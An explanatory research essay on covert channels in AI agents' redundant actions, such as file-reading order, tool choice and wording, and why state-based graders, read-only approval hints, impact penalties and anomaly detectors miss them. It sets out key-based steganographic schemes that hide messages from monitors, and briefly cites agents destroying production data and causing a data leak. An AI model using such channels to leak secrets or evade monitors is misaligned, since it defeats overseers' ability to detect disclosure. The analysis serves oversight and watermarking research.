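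According to *UniACE* (2026), the grader gets the goal state by replaying a reference sequence of actions in a copy of the environment. The agent doesn't have to follow that sequence. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to make such benchmarks harder and more varied, says that many sequences are correct as long as they lead to the target state. It adds that this reduces assessment to one yes-or-no check and overlooks properties of the sequence, such as efficiency. τ-bench can also check actions and messages, but in most tasks those checks don't count towards the main score.

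Later versions mostly keep this design. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms company whose customers have their own tools, so that agent and customer both change a shared state. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, extended it to voice calls and to a bank. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) packages an edition with 375 tasks. In the banking tasks of Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents, either by searching for keywords or by exploring the files with typed commands, depending on the setup. It succeeds if it makes the correct updates to the simulated database, such as freezing a card or issuing a credit. As in the ten-file example, but on a larger scale, two agents can search the documents in entirely different ways and receive the same score.

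Small decisions in the code can change what counts as the result. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version from the UK's AI Security Institute, documents an example. In Sierra's original code for the bank, the tool for submitting a report about an interest discrepancy had no table to write to, so the report silently disappeared. The institute's version adds the table. Its documentation states that this doesn't affect scoring, because the same code builds both the expected and the actual database. That is true for an agent that files the correct report, but not for one that files nothing when the task requires a report and the grader checks only the database. In the original code, filing a report and not filing one were redundant actions, because both left the database the same. An agent that filed nothing would therefore have matched the expected database in the original code, but would not match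 it in the repaired version.

Other benchmarks check for unwanted changes. AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, tests the final state for both task completion and unintended changes. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies a stricter rule to 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It compares snapshots of every table from before and after the run and lists every row the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task's author specifies the expected changes and any fields to ignore, and the agent fails if any other change appears.

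Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench, by contrast, checks only the target state and not whether the agent modified something unrelated. This seems wrong about the original benchmark, since an unrelated edit would make the final database differ from the goal. Their rule is still useful because it lets task designers describe the permitted changes without specifying the entire final database.

For the ten files, their comparison would contain one new item, the summary, which the author expected. It would not show reads, so the agent could open the files in any order and pass. If the simulated server stored the time each file was last opened, the order would appear as ten modified fields. The author would probably tell the grader to ignore these fields, because every successful run changes them. Pysklo and colleagues already allow this for unpredictable timestamps such as the time of the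 last update. They also leave notifications, analytics and caching out of their copies of the services, because they consider these invisible to the agent and irrelevant to the evaluation. These features are irrelevant to whether the agent did the job, but a colleague who receives a notification or an administrator who reads the analytics could learn something from them.

The recorded state can also cover less than a whole database. *DiagDBench* (2026) tests agents that repair faulty databases. To catch unnecessary changes, it runs the same queries before and after the repair and compares the answers. The queries must return something, since two empty answers would match without proving much. This comparison cannot distinguish between two repairs that leave these answers the same, even if a database administrator easily could.

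### Reading without asking

Graders judge an action after it happens, but an approval rule has to be applied beforehand, so it relies on a description of what the action will do. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting language models to tools. A server offers tools, such as one that reads a file. The client, which is the application the model runs in, decides whether to call a tool immediately or ask the user first. The July 2026 specification recommends always having a human in the loop but doesn't prescribe how (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

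To help clients decide, a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers explained them in a blog post, along with the defaults and an example of what a client might do:

| Hint | Question it answers | If the hint is missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | Assume it doesn't | Skip the confirmation |
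| Destructive | If it modifies things, can it destroy something and not just add? | Assume it can | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same inputs? | Assume it isn't | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside parties? | Assume it does | Check the output for untrusted content |

The maintainers say these hints are most often used to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server, but show a dialog before a tool deletes files. This is reasonable, because a user who has to approve ten reads in a row will probably stop reading the dialogs.

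In the ten-file example, the file server offers a reading tool with a truthful read-only hint, and the client approves all ten reads without asking. The contractor sees each request arrive at the server. A read-only search tool reveals even more, because the request includes the search terms. The open-world hint is mainly meant to warn the client about what comes back from outside, rather than about what its requests reveal. It also depends on the meaning of "external", which the maintainers note might be anything beyond the corporate network or anything beyond the local machine. A company could honestly mark its own file server as closed, even though an outside contractor maintains it.

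The maintainers warn that a server may lie about its tools, so clients must treat its hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Under the Model Context Protocol schema, servers also report their own names, and the protocol doesn't verify them. The maintainers write that the hints "aren't enforcement", and that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment in which programs run. They also stress that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are available in the same session.

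For this last point they cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can exploit an agent that has all three by planting instructions in, for example, a calendar event. Several proposals would add labels that help a client recognise this combination, and Model Context Protocol still lists the proposal on trust and sensitivity as a draft in a later overview of the group's work. Such labels could help against planted instructions, but they would help less in the ten-file example, where the assistant communicates by reading files and has no tool that anyone would label as a means of communication.

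A person who approved every read individually would see the order of the files but would have no particular reason to object to the contracts coming first.

### The argument, premise by premise

One short proof shows why all three approaches fail to distinguish the reading orders. Let f(s) and f(S′) be the monitored state before and after the agent acts, and let V be the overseer's verdict, which is a penalty, a score or a decision to approve.

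1. V depends only on f(s) and f(S′), plus perhaps some chance that has nothing to do with the agent's choice.
2. If actions a and b are redundant at s, they give every possible value of f(S′) the same probability.
3. Therefore a and b give every possible verdict the same probability.

To check the last step, write the probability of a verdict v after action a as a sum over the possible records u:

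P(V = v | s, a) = Σ P(V = v | f(s), u) × P(f(S′) = u | s, a)

The first factor in each term doesn't depend on the action (first premise), and the other factor doesn't change when b replaces a (second premise), so the two sums are equal.

An approval rule fits if one replaces f(S′) with the change stated in the tool's description. If a read-only hint is truthful, the tool changes nothing, whichever file it reads, so the client has the same grounds for approving each of the ten reads.

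Improving the grader's judgement can't help if the record stays the same, because even a much more intelligent model would see the same ten files and the same summary whatever the order. If the whole reward is a function of the monitored state, every order gets the same reward on average, including the one that reveals the takeover. Training on that reward therefore won't reliably remove or create an informative habit.

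The verdict is therefore the same for all redundant actions, but it can be a refusal. An overseer who refuses the assistant all access to the contractor's server forbids every reading order, so no signal gets through the log.

### Where the premises fail

The first premise is false for any overseer who judges actions directly. Turner and colleagues define their auxiliary goals over both states and actions, so a designer could include a goal that depends on which file the assistant opens. In their experiments, however, the random goals depended only on states. The ToolSandbox benchmark, as *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes it, checks milestones during a task and forbids certain events, so an agent can fail even if the final state is perfect. Inspect Evals requires particular tool calls in several of its domains, but requiring some calls does not limit what else the agent reads.

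Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, go furthest in this direction. They keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from any collection of auxiliary overseers, which may be smaller language models or simple rules:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here a₀ is a cautious default action, such as deferring to a person. Each score qᵢ can depend on the action itself. One overseer might give a lower score to opening the contracts first, and the penalty would then differ between two reads that leave every file unchanged. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent.

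But Overman and Bayati also adjust the weight of the penalty, λ, according to observed losses. After each action they add η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is the observed loss, α is the rate of loss the user will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, an action with an observed loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and an action with no observed loss lowers it by 0.005. A leak that nobody notices counts as no loss, so it makes the system slightly more permissive. Their guarantee that the average loss will settle at or below α applies to observed losses.

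The second premise can fail if the overseer keeps watching. Once the contractor has bought shares that would not otherwise have been bought, the two reading orders are no longer redundant for anyone who records trades. An impact penalty with a good enough model could register the purchase in advance, but a grader that stops when the summary is finished would miss it.

What an overseer can detect also depends on how often it measures the state. Suppose the task is to edit ten files in any order. The final contents are the same for every order, but the contents after the third edit depend on which files were edited first. A penalty applied at every step can therefore differ between orders that receive the same end-state grade. Measuring more often makes no difference in the original example, because the files don't change until the assistant writes the summary.

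### Damage and disclosure

The designers of these tools could reply that this is not a fault, because they built the tools to catch damage, not disclosure. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to keep agents from breaking vases, and Turner and colleagues wanted designers to be able to correct a mistake in the reward before the agent did something irreversible. The danger is real. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), which examines how developers test the software around agents, cites a 2025 incident report about an agent on the programming platform Replit. The agent reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze and caused the loss of production data. Comparing the database before and after would have revealed the loss immediately.

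Graders based on state deliberately treat equivalent routes alike, which is also a strength. Pysklo and colleagues point out that graders that demand a particular sequence of tool calls fail agents that solve the task in another valid way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench partly because comparing databases gives an unambiguous test of success. A grader that marked agents down for reading in an unusual order would lose both advantages and mostly penalize agents that had done nothing wrong.

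This is a convincing defence of the tools, but a less convincing one of how people use the results. A pass from Agent-Diff is good evidence that an agent changed nothing it shouldn't have in the simulated services. It isn't evidence that the agent kept a secret, though a phrase such as "no side effects" can easily suggest that it is. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools goes further, because it treats the absence of damage as enough reason to act without asking. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* also cites a newspaper report from March 2026 that an AI agent's instruction at Meta led to a large leak of sensitive data to employees. If someone changed access rights along the way, comparing those rights before and after would reveal the change, but if people only read the data shown to them, comparing the data would reveal nothing.

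Amodei and colleagues described side effects as a stand-in for their real concern, harm to the interests of others. By that standard, disclosure falls within the original purpose of this research, even though a penalty on changes to the state doesn't measure it. The company in the takeover example would probably rather restore a deleted file from a backup than have the contractor know about the offer, because it can't undo the disclosure.

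## How much redundant actions can carry, and at what cost

So far, the secret in the ten-file example has had only two possible values. The order in which the files are read could reveal much more, and counting the possible orders gives the limit.

### Counting the orders

The assistant can open any of the ten files first, any of the remaining nine second, and so on. The number of possible orders is therefore

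10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800

If the contractor considers all the orders equally likely beforehand, seeing one of them in the log provides log₂ 3,628,800, or about 21.8 bits. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values and needs only about 13.3 bits, so a single reading order could identify it with about 8.5 bits to spare. Eight files would be enough, since they can be read in 40,320 orders, but seven would be too few, with only 5,040.

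The size of the secret also limits how much the order can reveal. The order can reveal at most 1 bit about whether the company accepted the takeover offer, however many files there are. A low capacity protects a large file far better than a password, because the large file takes much longer to leak. A one-megabyte file that can't be compressed further contains 8 million bits, and an assistant that did the ten-file task once a day would need about 1,000 years to transmit it through the order of reading.

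When choices are independent, the bits they can carry add up. Suppose the assistant can open each of the ten files with either of two equivalent commands, and the log records which one it used. Each order then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. The numbers of options multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total rises by 10 bits to 31.8. Choices that restrict one another carry less. If the assistant has to open an index file first, only the order of the other nine files can vary, and it carries at most 18.5 bits.

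Noise lowers the total. If the server writes its log entries in pairs and loses the order within each pair, the contractor can distinguish only 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 orders, which is 16.8 bits, or one bit less for each pair. Random errors do more damage because the receiver doesn't know where they are. For a yes-or-no choice that the receiver misreads with probability e, the capacity is

1 − h(e), where h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e))

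If e is 10%, ten such choices can carry only about 5.3 bits, even though nine of them arrive correctly on average. If e is 50%, they carry no information.

### The price of a signal

In the ten-file example, every order earns the same reward, so the assistant can signal without losing any. In many tasks, though, the actions that would inform a receiver earn less reward. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A sender learns which of two equally likely messages to convey and picks one of three actions, which earn rewards of 4, 3 and 0. A receiver sees the action and guesses the message.

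A sender who always takes the best action earns 4 and conveys nothing. If the sender instead takes the best action for one message and the second-best for the other, the receiver always guesses correctly and the sender earns 3.5 on average, so sending one bit loses half a point. If the pair also get a bonus ζ for each correct guess, signalling earns them 3.5 + ζ, while ignoring the message and guessing at random earns 4 + ζ/2, so signalling is better when ζ is above 1. If the best two actions both earned 4, any positive bonus would make signalling better.

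Sokota and colleagues also explain why a pair who learn by trial and error may never discover this code. Once the sender has learned to always take the best action, the receiver has no reason to attend to that action, so the sender gains nothing by varying it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary training would often produce deliberate codes by chance, but it doesn't apply to a sender and receiver who agree on a code in advance.

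### A receiver who sees only states

The capacity that Wu and colleagues derived for a receiver who sees only states takes no account of reward. They also calculate how much of it remains when the agent must earn an average reward of at least V. With X again for the action, and S and S⁺ for the current and next states, this is

C(V) = max I(X; S⁺ | S), over policies with average reward ≥ V

Wu and colleagues describe each policy by the fraction of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. The average reward is a weighted sum of these fractions, and the information is a concave function of them, so standard optimisation methods can find the maximum. They prove that C(V) is concave too. This is bad for an overseer who watches the reward, because the first small sacrifice of reward from the best possible policy adds the most information per point of reward lost.

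One of their test environments is simple enough to work out by hand. In Lucky Wheel, a wheel has three regions worth 5, 0 and −5 points. On each spin the player chooses a direction. The wheel moves one region that way 80% of the time and stays put otherwise, and the player scores the region where the pointer is. The best policy moves back and forth between the regions worth 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 points. To signal, the player can occasionally turn towards the bad region instead. A receiver who sees the regions can infer the direction whenever the wheel moves, which gives these values:

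| How often the player turns towards the bad region | Average reward per spin | Information per spin |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.50 | 0 bits |
| 1% of the time | 2.44 | 0.06 bits |
| 10% of the time | 1.94 | 0.34 bits |
| Either direction equally often, from every region | 0 | 0.80 bits |

In the second and third rows, the player always moves from the bad region to the best one. The last row shows the wheel's full capacity. Giving up 2.5% of the reward provides 8% of that capacity, and giving up 22% provides 43%.

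These limits assume very long messages and an ideal code. Wu and colleagues trained a pair of neural networks, called Act2Comm, to see what is feasible in practice. One network chooses actions that encode a message while imitating a target policy, and the other decodes the message from the states. The best policy for the wheel is deterministic, and when they put a heavy weight on imitating it, every message led to the same behaviour and the receiver got half the bits wrong, no better than guessing.

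With a lighter weight, messages got through but reduced the reward. In Catch the Ball, a ball falls through a grid of three rows while the player moves a board along the bottom to catch it. The best average reward is 1.66 per step. When the board always moved as instructed, Act2Comm sent one bit every five steps without error and earned 1.5, or 1.6 if the receiver could tolerate one wrong bit in 10,000. The reward fell further in Erratic Robot, where a robot collects goods on a grid of sixteen squares and sometimes takes an unintended extra step. Sending one bit every five steps without error lowered the reward from 0.753 to 0.45, a loss of 40%.

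Some of the lost reward seems to come from the method rather than the games. In Catch the Ball, the player gets three moves per ball, and the board never has to travel more than two squares, so there is always a spare move. A player could therefore catch every ball and still convey at least one bit per ball, or a third of a bit per step, through the timing of the board's moves. The reward depends only on whether the board catches the ball, just as a grade based on the final database doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Act2Comm lost reward even when sending fewer bits per step, probably because its training pushed it towards one particular best policy and left much of the freedom in timing unused.

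Another experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this reading. They gave Act2Comm a target policy that chose the wheel's direction at random, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Sending messages barely lowered the reward compared with that policy. The receiver got about 0.3% of bits wrong at one bit per five spins, and about 4% at one bit per four. According to the capacity formula, the same policy could carry about 0.7 bits per spin. The trained system was well below that limit, so its results don't rule out a better code that carries more.

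The formula also settles what redundant actions are worth to a receiver who sees only states. Put all the actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities into one group, and let G be the group that the chosen action belongs to. The next state depends on the action only through its group, so

I(X; S⁺ | S) = I(G; S⁺ | S) ≤ log₂(largest number of groups available in any state)

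Choosing between two members of the same group therefore conveys nothing. If the wheel had a third button that did the same thing as the clockwise button, the capacity would still be 0.8 bits. But someone who could see which button the player pressed could get up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, from the choice. In the ten-file example, all 3,628,800 orders are in one group for a receiver who sees only the contents of the files and the summary.

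### A receiver who sees the actions

In the work of Sokota and colleagues, the receiver gets the complete record of states and actions, so an action's effect on the environment doesn't limit what it can convey. The limit depends on how unpredictable the agent's actions can be while it still does its task well.

Sokota and colleagues' method, MEME, has two stages. First, they train a policy that earns a high reward and is otherwise as random as possible. The message then influences which of that policy's random choices the agent makes. They prove that, averaged over messages, each action keeps the probability it had under the original policy, so the average reward doesn't change.

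Sokota and colleagues first tested this on a four-by-four grid, where the agent has eight steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. Only 20 routes take the minimum of six steps, too few to distinguish 128 messages. But arriving in eight steps earns the same reward, and more than 300 routes arrive in time. MEME achieved optimal or nearly optimal results both at conveying one of 128 messages and at the task. An agent trained directly to do both, paired with a perfect receiver, conveyed the right message only slightly more than half the time.

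The larger tests used two standard games: Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Pong, a simple form of table tennis. Each message was a black-and-white image, 16 × 16 pixels (256 bits) for Cartpole and 22 × 22 (484 bits) for Pong. At suitable settings the receiver recovered every pixel while the agent achieved the maximum score, so an overseer who looked only at the score would have seen no sign of the messages.

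Sokota and colleagues then replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. When they replaced 5% of actions, the Cartpole agent kept its full score, and the errors in the image were hard to see. The Pong agent still transmitted the image perfectly but won only about 80% of its games. At 50%, neither the message nor the play was usable in either game.

These results look much better for the sender than those of Wu and colleagues. The receiver's wider view is probably one reason, but the games and methods also differ, so the comparison can't show how much the wider view helps.

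Sokota and colleagues suggest that an agent could use their method to communicate under hostile observation and deny it, because its actions keep their usual probabilities. However, they acknowledge that these probabilities hold only on average over messages. Suppose an assistant normally opens the contracts first on half of all days, and uses that choice to signal whether the company has accepted the offer. If both answers are equally likely, the average stays at one half. But once the company has accepted, the assistant opens the contracts first every day. After ten days, an overseer who reads the log and knows the normal pattern would see a run that has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring under ordinary behaviour.

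### The prisoners and the warden

Cryptographers have long asked whether an overseer can detect a hidden message from statistics alone. In *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, Simmons (1984) posed the question as a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They may exchange messages, but a warden reads everything and will separate them at the first sign of a secret. Encryption doesn't help, because an unreadable message would make the warden suspicious.

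Simmons's own solution used redundancy in the messages. The prisoners attach extra digits that prove a message is genuine, and they give up some of this protection to carry hidden information. According to his summary in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, each hidden bit uses up one bit of authentication and leaves the open message that the warden reads unchanged. For example, if 20 bits of authentication give a forger about one chance in a million, using 8 of them for a secret raises that to about one in 4,000. The higher risk matters only if someone tries to forge a message.

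Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's task into a statistical test. Let P(x) be the probability of observing x when a sender is innocent, and Q(x) the probability when the sender is hiding messages. Cachin measures the difference by the relative entropy:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. Cachin then calls the system perfectly secure, because the warden can do no better than guess. If it is above zero, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender must still miss a guilty one with probability at least 2⁻ᴰ, whatever test the warden uses.

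Suppose an innocent assistant opens the contracts first 50% of the time, and a signalling one does so 60% of the time. The relative entropy is about 0.029 bits per task and adds up over independent tasks. After 100 tasks, a warden who makes no false accusations would miss the signal at least 13% of the time. After 1,000 tasks, this lower limit falls to about one in 700 million. Cachin also shows that if the warden accepts a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test's chance of missing the signal falls exponentially with the number of tasks, at a rate set by the relative entropy. A small, steady shift in behaviour therefore becomes easy to detect in a long record if the overseer knows what innocent behaviour looks like.

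That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In Cachin's model, messages that look like random bits are perfectly secure if innocent messages are random bits too, but he remarks that no warden would let prisoners exchange such messages. The security therefore depends on how accurately the model describes innocent behaviour. He also imagines a sender who has a set of pictures that look the same to a human and sends one at random even when there is nothing to hide. This is close to an agent that picks at random among equivalent actions, which is harmless in itself but makes a choice that hides a message look normal.

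*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives how much a sender can hide without changing the statistics at all. Under Cachin's definition, each use of a noiseless channel can carry at most the entropy of innocent behaviour. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes systems that approach this limit over long sequences. If the hidden information already looks like random noise, the sender can avoid detection without a secret key, though a key keeps others from reading it.

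This limit is more useful to an overseer than the count of possible orders. Suppose the assistant reads the ten files alphabetically nine times out of ten and otherwise picks another order at random. The entropy of the order is then about 2.6 bits, not 21.8. An assistant that keeps exactly this pattern can't convey more than 2.6 bits per task on average. If it usually reads the files alphabetically every time, it can't convey anything through the order without departing from that behaviour.

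A sender might accept a very small shift. Halving the shift in the example above, from 60% to 55%, reduces the relative entropy to about a quarter. The sender can therefore keep the total evidence constant over N tasks by shrinking the shift in proportion to 1/√N, but the number of unusual actions then grows only as √N. *Covert Communication via Action-Dependent States* (ZivariFard and Wang, 2025) describes the corresponding law for noisy channels where an innocent sender always transmits the same symbol. A sender can normally get only about √N bits past the warden in N uses of the channel, which is on the order of 100 bits for 10,000 uses.

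The law has two exceptions that matter for agents. If the warden cannot distinguish a mixture of other symbols from the innocent symbol, the length of the hidden message can grow in proportion to N. The same applies to an agent if a random mixture of its other actions gives the overseer's record the same probabilities as its default action. The sender can also exceed the law's limit when the warden is unsure what the channel looks like without a message, and overseers of AI agents are often unsure what innocent behaviour looks like.

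### The same behaviour for every message

MEME preserves an agent's usual behaviour only on average, so an overseer may notice if the agent sends the same message repeatedly. *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) removes this weakness by requiring the agent's actions to have their prescribed probabilities in every state and for every message. This matters for watermarking, one of the paper's applications, because a developer repeatedly embeds the same identification number in an agent's behaviour.

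The requirement seems to rule out communication. Write a for the action, m for the message and s for the state. If the probabilities of a are the same for every m, then a is independent of m once s is known, and

I(a; m | s) = 0

Chen and Gündüz get around this by giving the sender and receiver a shared supply of random numbers, which two parties can generate from a secret key. With u for the shared random number at a given step, the agent can satisfy

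I(a; m | s) = 0 and I(a; m | s, u) > 0

The same principle underlies the one-time pad, a method of encryption. Suppose a policy calls for two equivalent actions with equal probability, and the agent and receiver both know the result of a secret coin toss. The agent takes the action that matches the coin to send the first of two messages, and takes the other action to send the second. To an outsider, each action has a probability of one half whatever the message is. The receiver compares the action with the coin and learns one bit.

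Chen and Gündüz extend this to policies with unequal probabilities and to receivers who see only states. The environment then adds noise, because the same action may lead to different states. But the agent sees the same states as the receiver, so it can work out what the receiver should believe at each point and use later actions to resolve any remaining doubt. Chen and Gündüz prove that the action probabilities stay exactly as prescribed for every message, so the expected reward doesn't change. They also prove that the chance of a decoding error goes to zero as the sequence gets longer.

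They tested the method in three simulated environments: a slippery frozen lake with 64 states, a taxi service with 500, and a battery used to buy and sell electricity, with 1,000. For each of eight messages, they compared how often the agent took each action with the probabilities in its original policy. The average total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of actions, was between 0.006 and 0.030. In theory, the distance is zero, but small differences like these are expected when frequencies are estimated from a limited number of runs. The rewards were also nearly the same for all messages.

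Chen and Gündüz tested watermarking by embedding identification numbers in the behaviour of the lake and battery agents. In the taxi environment they tested provenance, which means identifying the agent or session that produced a record. They counted a trial as a success only if the receiver recovered every bit. Accuracy approached 100% after about 40 to 50 steps for all the message lengths in these tests. When the sender adapted to what the receiver already knew, a 10-bit message reached 99% accuracy after 50 steps. Without this adaptation, accuracy reached only about 25% after 100 steps. The method also worked when both parties had only an estimate of how the environment behaved, though they needed more steps when the estimate was poor.

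More random policies gave higher accuracy because they left the agent more choices in which to embed a message. Accuracy fell when the taxi environment made movement less predictable, because the agent's choices were then harder to infer from the states.

Chen and Gündüz intend legitimate uses, and they mention similar watermarks for language-model agents, where the detector reads the actions directly. The same mathematics could also be used to leak information. Their experiments show that such a channel works when someone deliberately builds it in a fairly small simulated world, but they don't test whether a trained agent would ever develop one by itself.

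### What detectors and penalties can still catch

An anomaly detector flags behaviour that would be unlikely for a normal agent. A detector that sees only the agent's states and actions cannot detect a scheme of the kind Chen and Gündüz describe, because each action has its normal probability given everything that happened before it. The whole record therefore has the same distribution as an innocent agent's. The relative entropy between the two distributions is zero for a record of any length, so collecting a longer record, lowering the threshold or using a more intelligent detector would not help.

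The same applies to some penalties on departure from a reference policy. Several methods of training subtract from the reward a multiple of

D(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))

Here π is the agent's policy and π₀ is the reference policy, often an earlier version of the same model. If the trainer estimates π from how often the agent takes each action, the penalty is zero for every message.

But whether the penalty detects the signal can depend on where the shared random numbers enter the system. Suppose the agent takes the secret coin from the earlier example as input, such as a key in its memory. Given the message and the coin, the agent then assigns probability 1 to one action. A trainer who calculates the penalty from the agent's probabilities gets log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit per choice, so the penalty detects the signal. If the random numbers instead enter in a separate program that draws an action from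 the model's probabilities, those probabilities don't change and the penalty misses the signal. An overseer therefore has reason to inspect that program as well as the model.

A penalty of this kind can also preserve the randomness that lets an agent hide a message, because staying close to a random reference policy keeps the agent random. But if the reference policy always takes the same action in each state, an agent that matches it exactly has no choice of actions left to carry a message, as when Act2Comm imitated the best policy for the wheel.

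The proof that detectors must fail depends on assumptions that an overseer might be able to break. The first is that the sender and receiver share a key the overseer lacks. An assistant and a contractor who have never arranged anything share no key. An accidental habit, such as opening the contracts first because the conversation was about a takeover, doesn't involve one either. The habit makes I(a; m | s) greater than zero, so an overseer who knows the secret and has enough records can find the connection. Statistical tests therefore remain useful against side channels and careless senders. A sender without a key can still escape detection if the hidden information is itself random, like a well-chosen password, but sending the same password repeatedly would show up as a pattern.

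The shared random numbers must also be new at every step. If a key produces the same numbers in two runs, an agent sending the same message will make the same supposedly random choices in the same situations. Comparing the two runs would expose the repetition, even though each would look normal alone.

Another assumption is that the policy is random in at least one state that the agent keeps returning to. If the receiver sees only states, the actions available in that state must also have different effects. Reading files in a different order doesn't meet this condition if the receiver sees only the files' contents, but it does if the receiver can also see the log.

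Finally, the sender needs enough steps. Chen and Gündüz's guarantee applies to sequences that grow without limit, and their 10-bit message took about 50 steps to become reliable. An agent that takes only a few actions before its session ends would have trouble sending a four-digit code this way through a noisy environment. But a receiver who can see the order of ten reads in a log faces no such noise, and a single bit about a takeover needs only one random choice between two equally likely actions.

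## Signals in the wording, formatting and tool choices of language models

A yes-or-no secret needs only one free choice, and a language-model agent makes many of them in an ordinary task. It words and lays out its answers, fills in the arguments of its tools, and picks which tools to use. Many checks treat the options as equal:

| Choice | Two options | A check that treats them alike |
|---|---|---|
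| Wording | "The order has shipped" or "We have sent the order" | A grader that compares meanings |
| Layout | A list or a paragraph | The same grader |
| Order of fields | The name before the date, or the date before the name | A program that looks up each field by its label |
| Spelling of an argument | A file's full path, or its path from the current folder | A tool that opens the same file either way |
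| Tool | Searching for a file or listing the folder | A comparison of databases |
| Plan | Looking up the customer's order before the refund rules, or after | A comparison of databases |

Some receivers see only some of these signals. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that an agent's log usually keeps its tool calls and their results but loses most of the words the model wrote along the way. In an example from *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a model writes that Alice bookmarked a post with a certain tag, but the platform records only "bookmarking" and "tagging". Someone who reads those records could learn from the agent's choice of actions but not from its wording, while a customer who sees only the final reply could learn only from the wording.

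A choice conveys little information when the model strongly favors one option. If it picks one of two tools 95% of the time, for example, the choice has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. Developers can remove random variation by making the model always take its most probable option, but the choice could still leak information because knowing about a takeover may change which option is most probable.

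### Watermarks in an agent's actions

Some researchers put watermarks into these choices so that a developer can later prove that its agent produced a given log. These authorised signals show how much information someone with the right key can read from an agent that is doing its job normally.

AgentMark has the model estimate the probability of each possible next step. A separate program then picks the step, using a secret key and the identification number it has to embed. The program still picks each step with the probability the model gave it, following the same principle as Chen and Gündüz's scheme. The older "red–green" method instead makes the agent choose half of the options more often than it otherwise would.

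Huang and colleagues tested both methods on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and ToolBench, where agents choose among real online services. Gao and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the model GPT-5.4-mini:

| Test | Success without a watermark | With AgentMark | With red–green | AgentMark's bits per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar settings (original) | 89.5% | 89.3% | 78.8% | 25.5 |
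| ALFWorld, new settings (original) | 96.8% | 97.5% | 94.5% | 28.4 |
| ToolBench (original) | 59.9% | 59.7% | 58.5% | 4.9 |
| ALFWorld, familiar settings (repeat) | 82.4% | 84.0% | 74.3% | 53.9 |
| ALFWorld, new settings (repeat) | 81.3% | 83.8% | 78.1% | 49.3 |
| ToolBench (repeat) | 77.2% | 78.9% | 77.6% | 1.7 |

A household task carried more information than the order of ten files, which can hold 21.8 bits, with no visible loss of performance. The red–green method lowered performance by up to 10.7 percentage points, probably because it sometimes pushed the agent away from the only sensible next step.

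The two sets of capacities differ a lot, so the task alone does not determine how much information an agent's choices can carry. ToolBench runs took about seven steps in the original test and two in the repeat. ALFWorld runs were of similar length in both, but each step carried about twice as much information in the repeat, perhaps because that model spread its probabilities more evenly.

To read the number, the decoder needs the log, the key, the context of each step and the probabilities the model gave. When Huang and colleagues reworded the observations without changing their meaning, only 17% of the steps still yielded the same bits.

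TRACE answers a single yes-or-no question, whether a particular agent produced a log, so it has no bits per task to report. Gao and colleagues designed it for disputes in which a reseller stores the log and may have edited it. One of its two marks is in the choice of actions. The detector gives each choice a score that averages 1 for an unmarked agent. For a marked one,

average score ≥ 1 + H/2

Here H is the entropy of the choice in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A forced choice has no entropy, so it adds no evidence. With two equally likely tools, the bound is 1.35 and the exact average is 1.5. At that average, a typical marked log would need about 28 such choices to reach the level that only 1% of unmarked logs exceed.

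The other mark is in the number of log entries. After some decisions, the agent's software adds a record that repeats information the agent already has, without calling a tool or affecting the environment. These records added 11 to 12 lines per household task, and the success rate stayed within 1.2 points of the unmarked agent's in all three tests. A grader that compares only final states could not detect them.

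At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Gao and colleagues identified the agent from its choices in a single ALFWorld run 87% to 94% of the time. ToolBench runs had only about 1.4 real choices each, too few for any method to work on one run, but when they pooled ten runs, they identified the agent every time from the count of entries.

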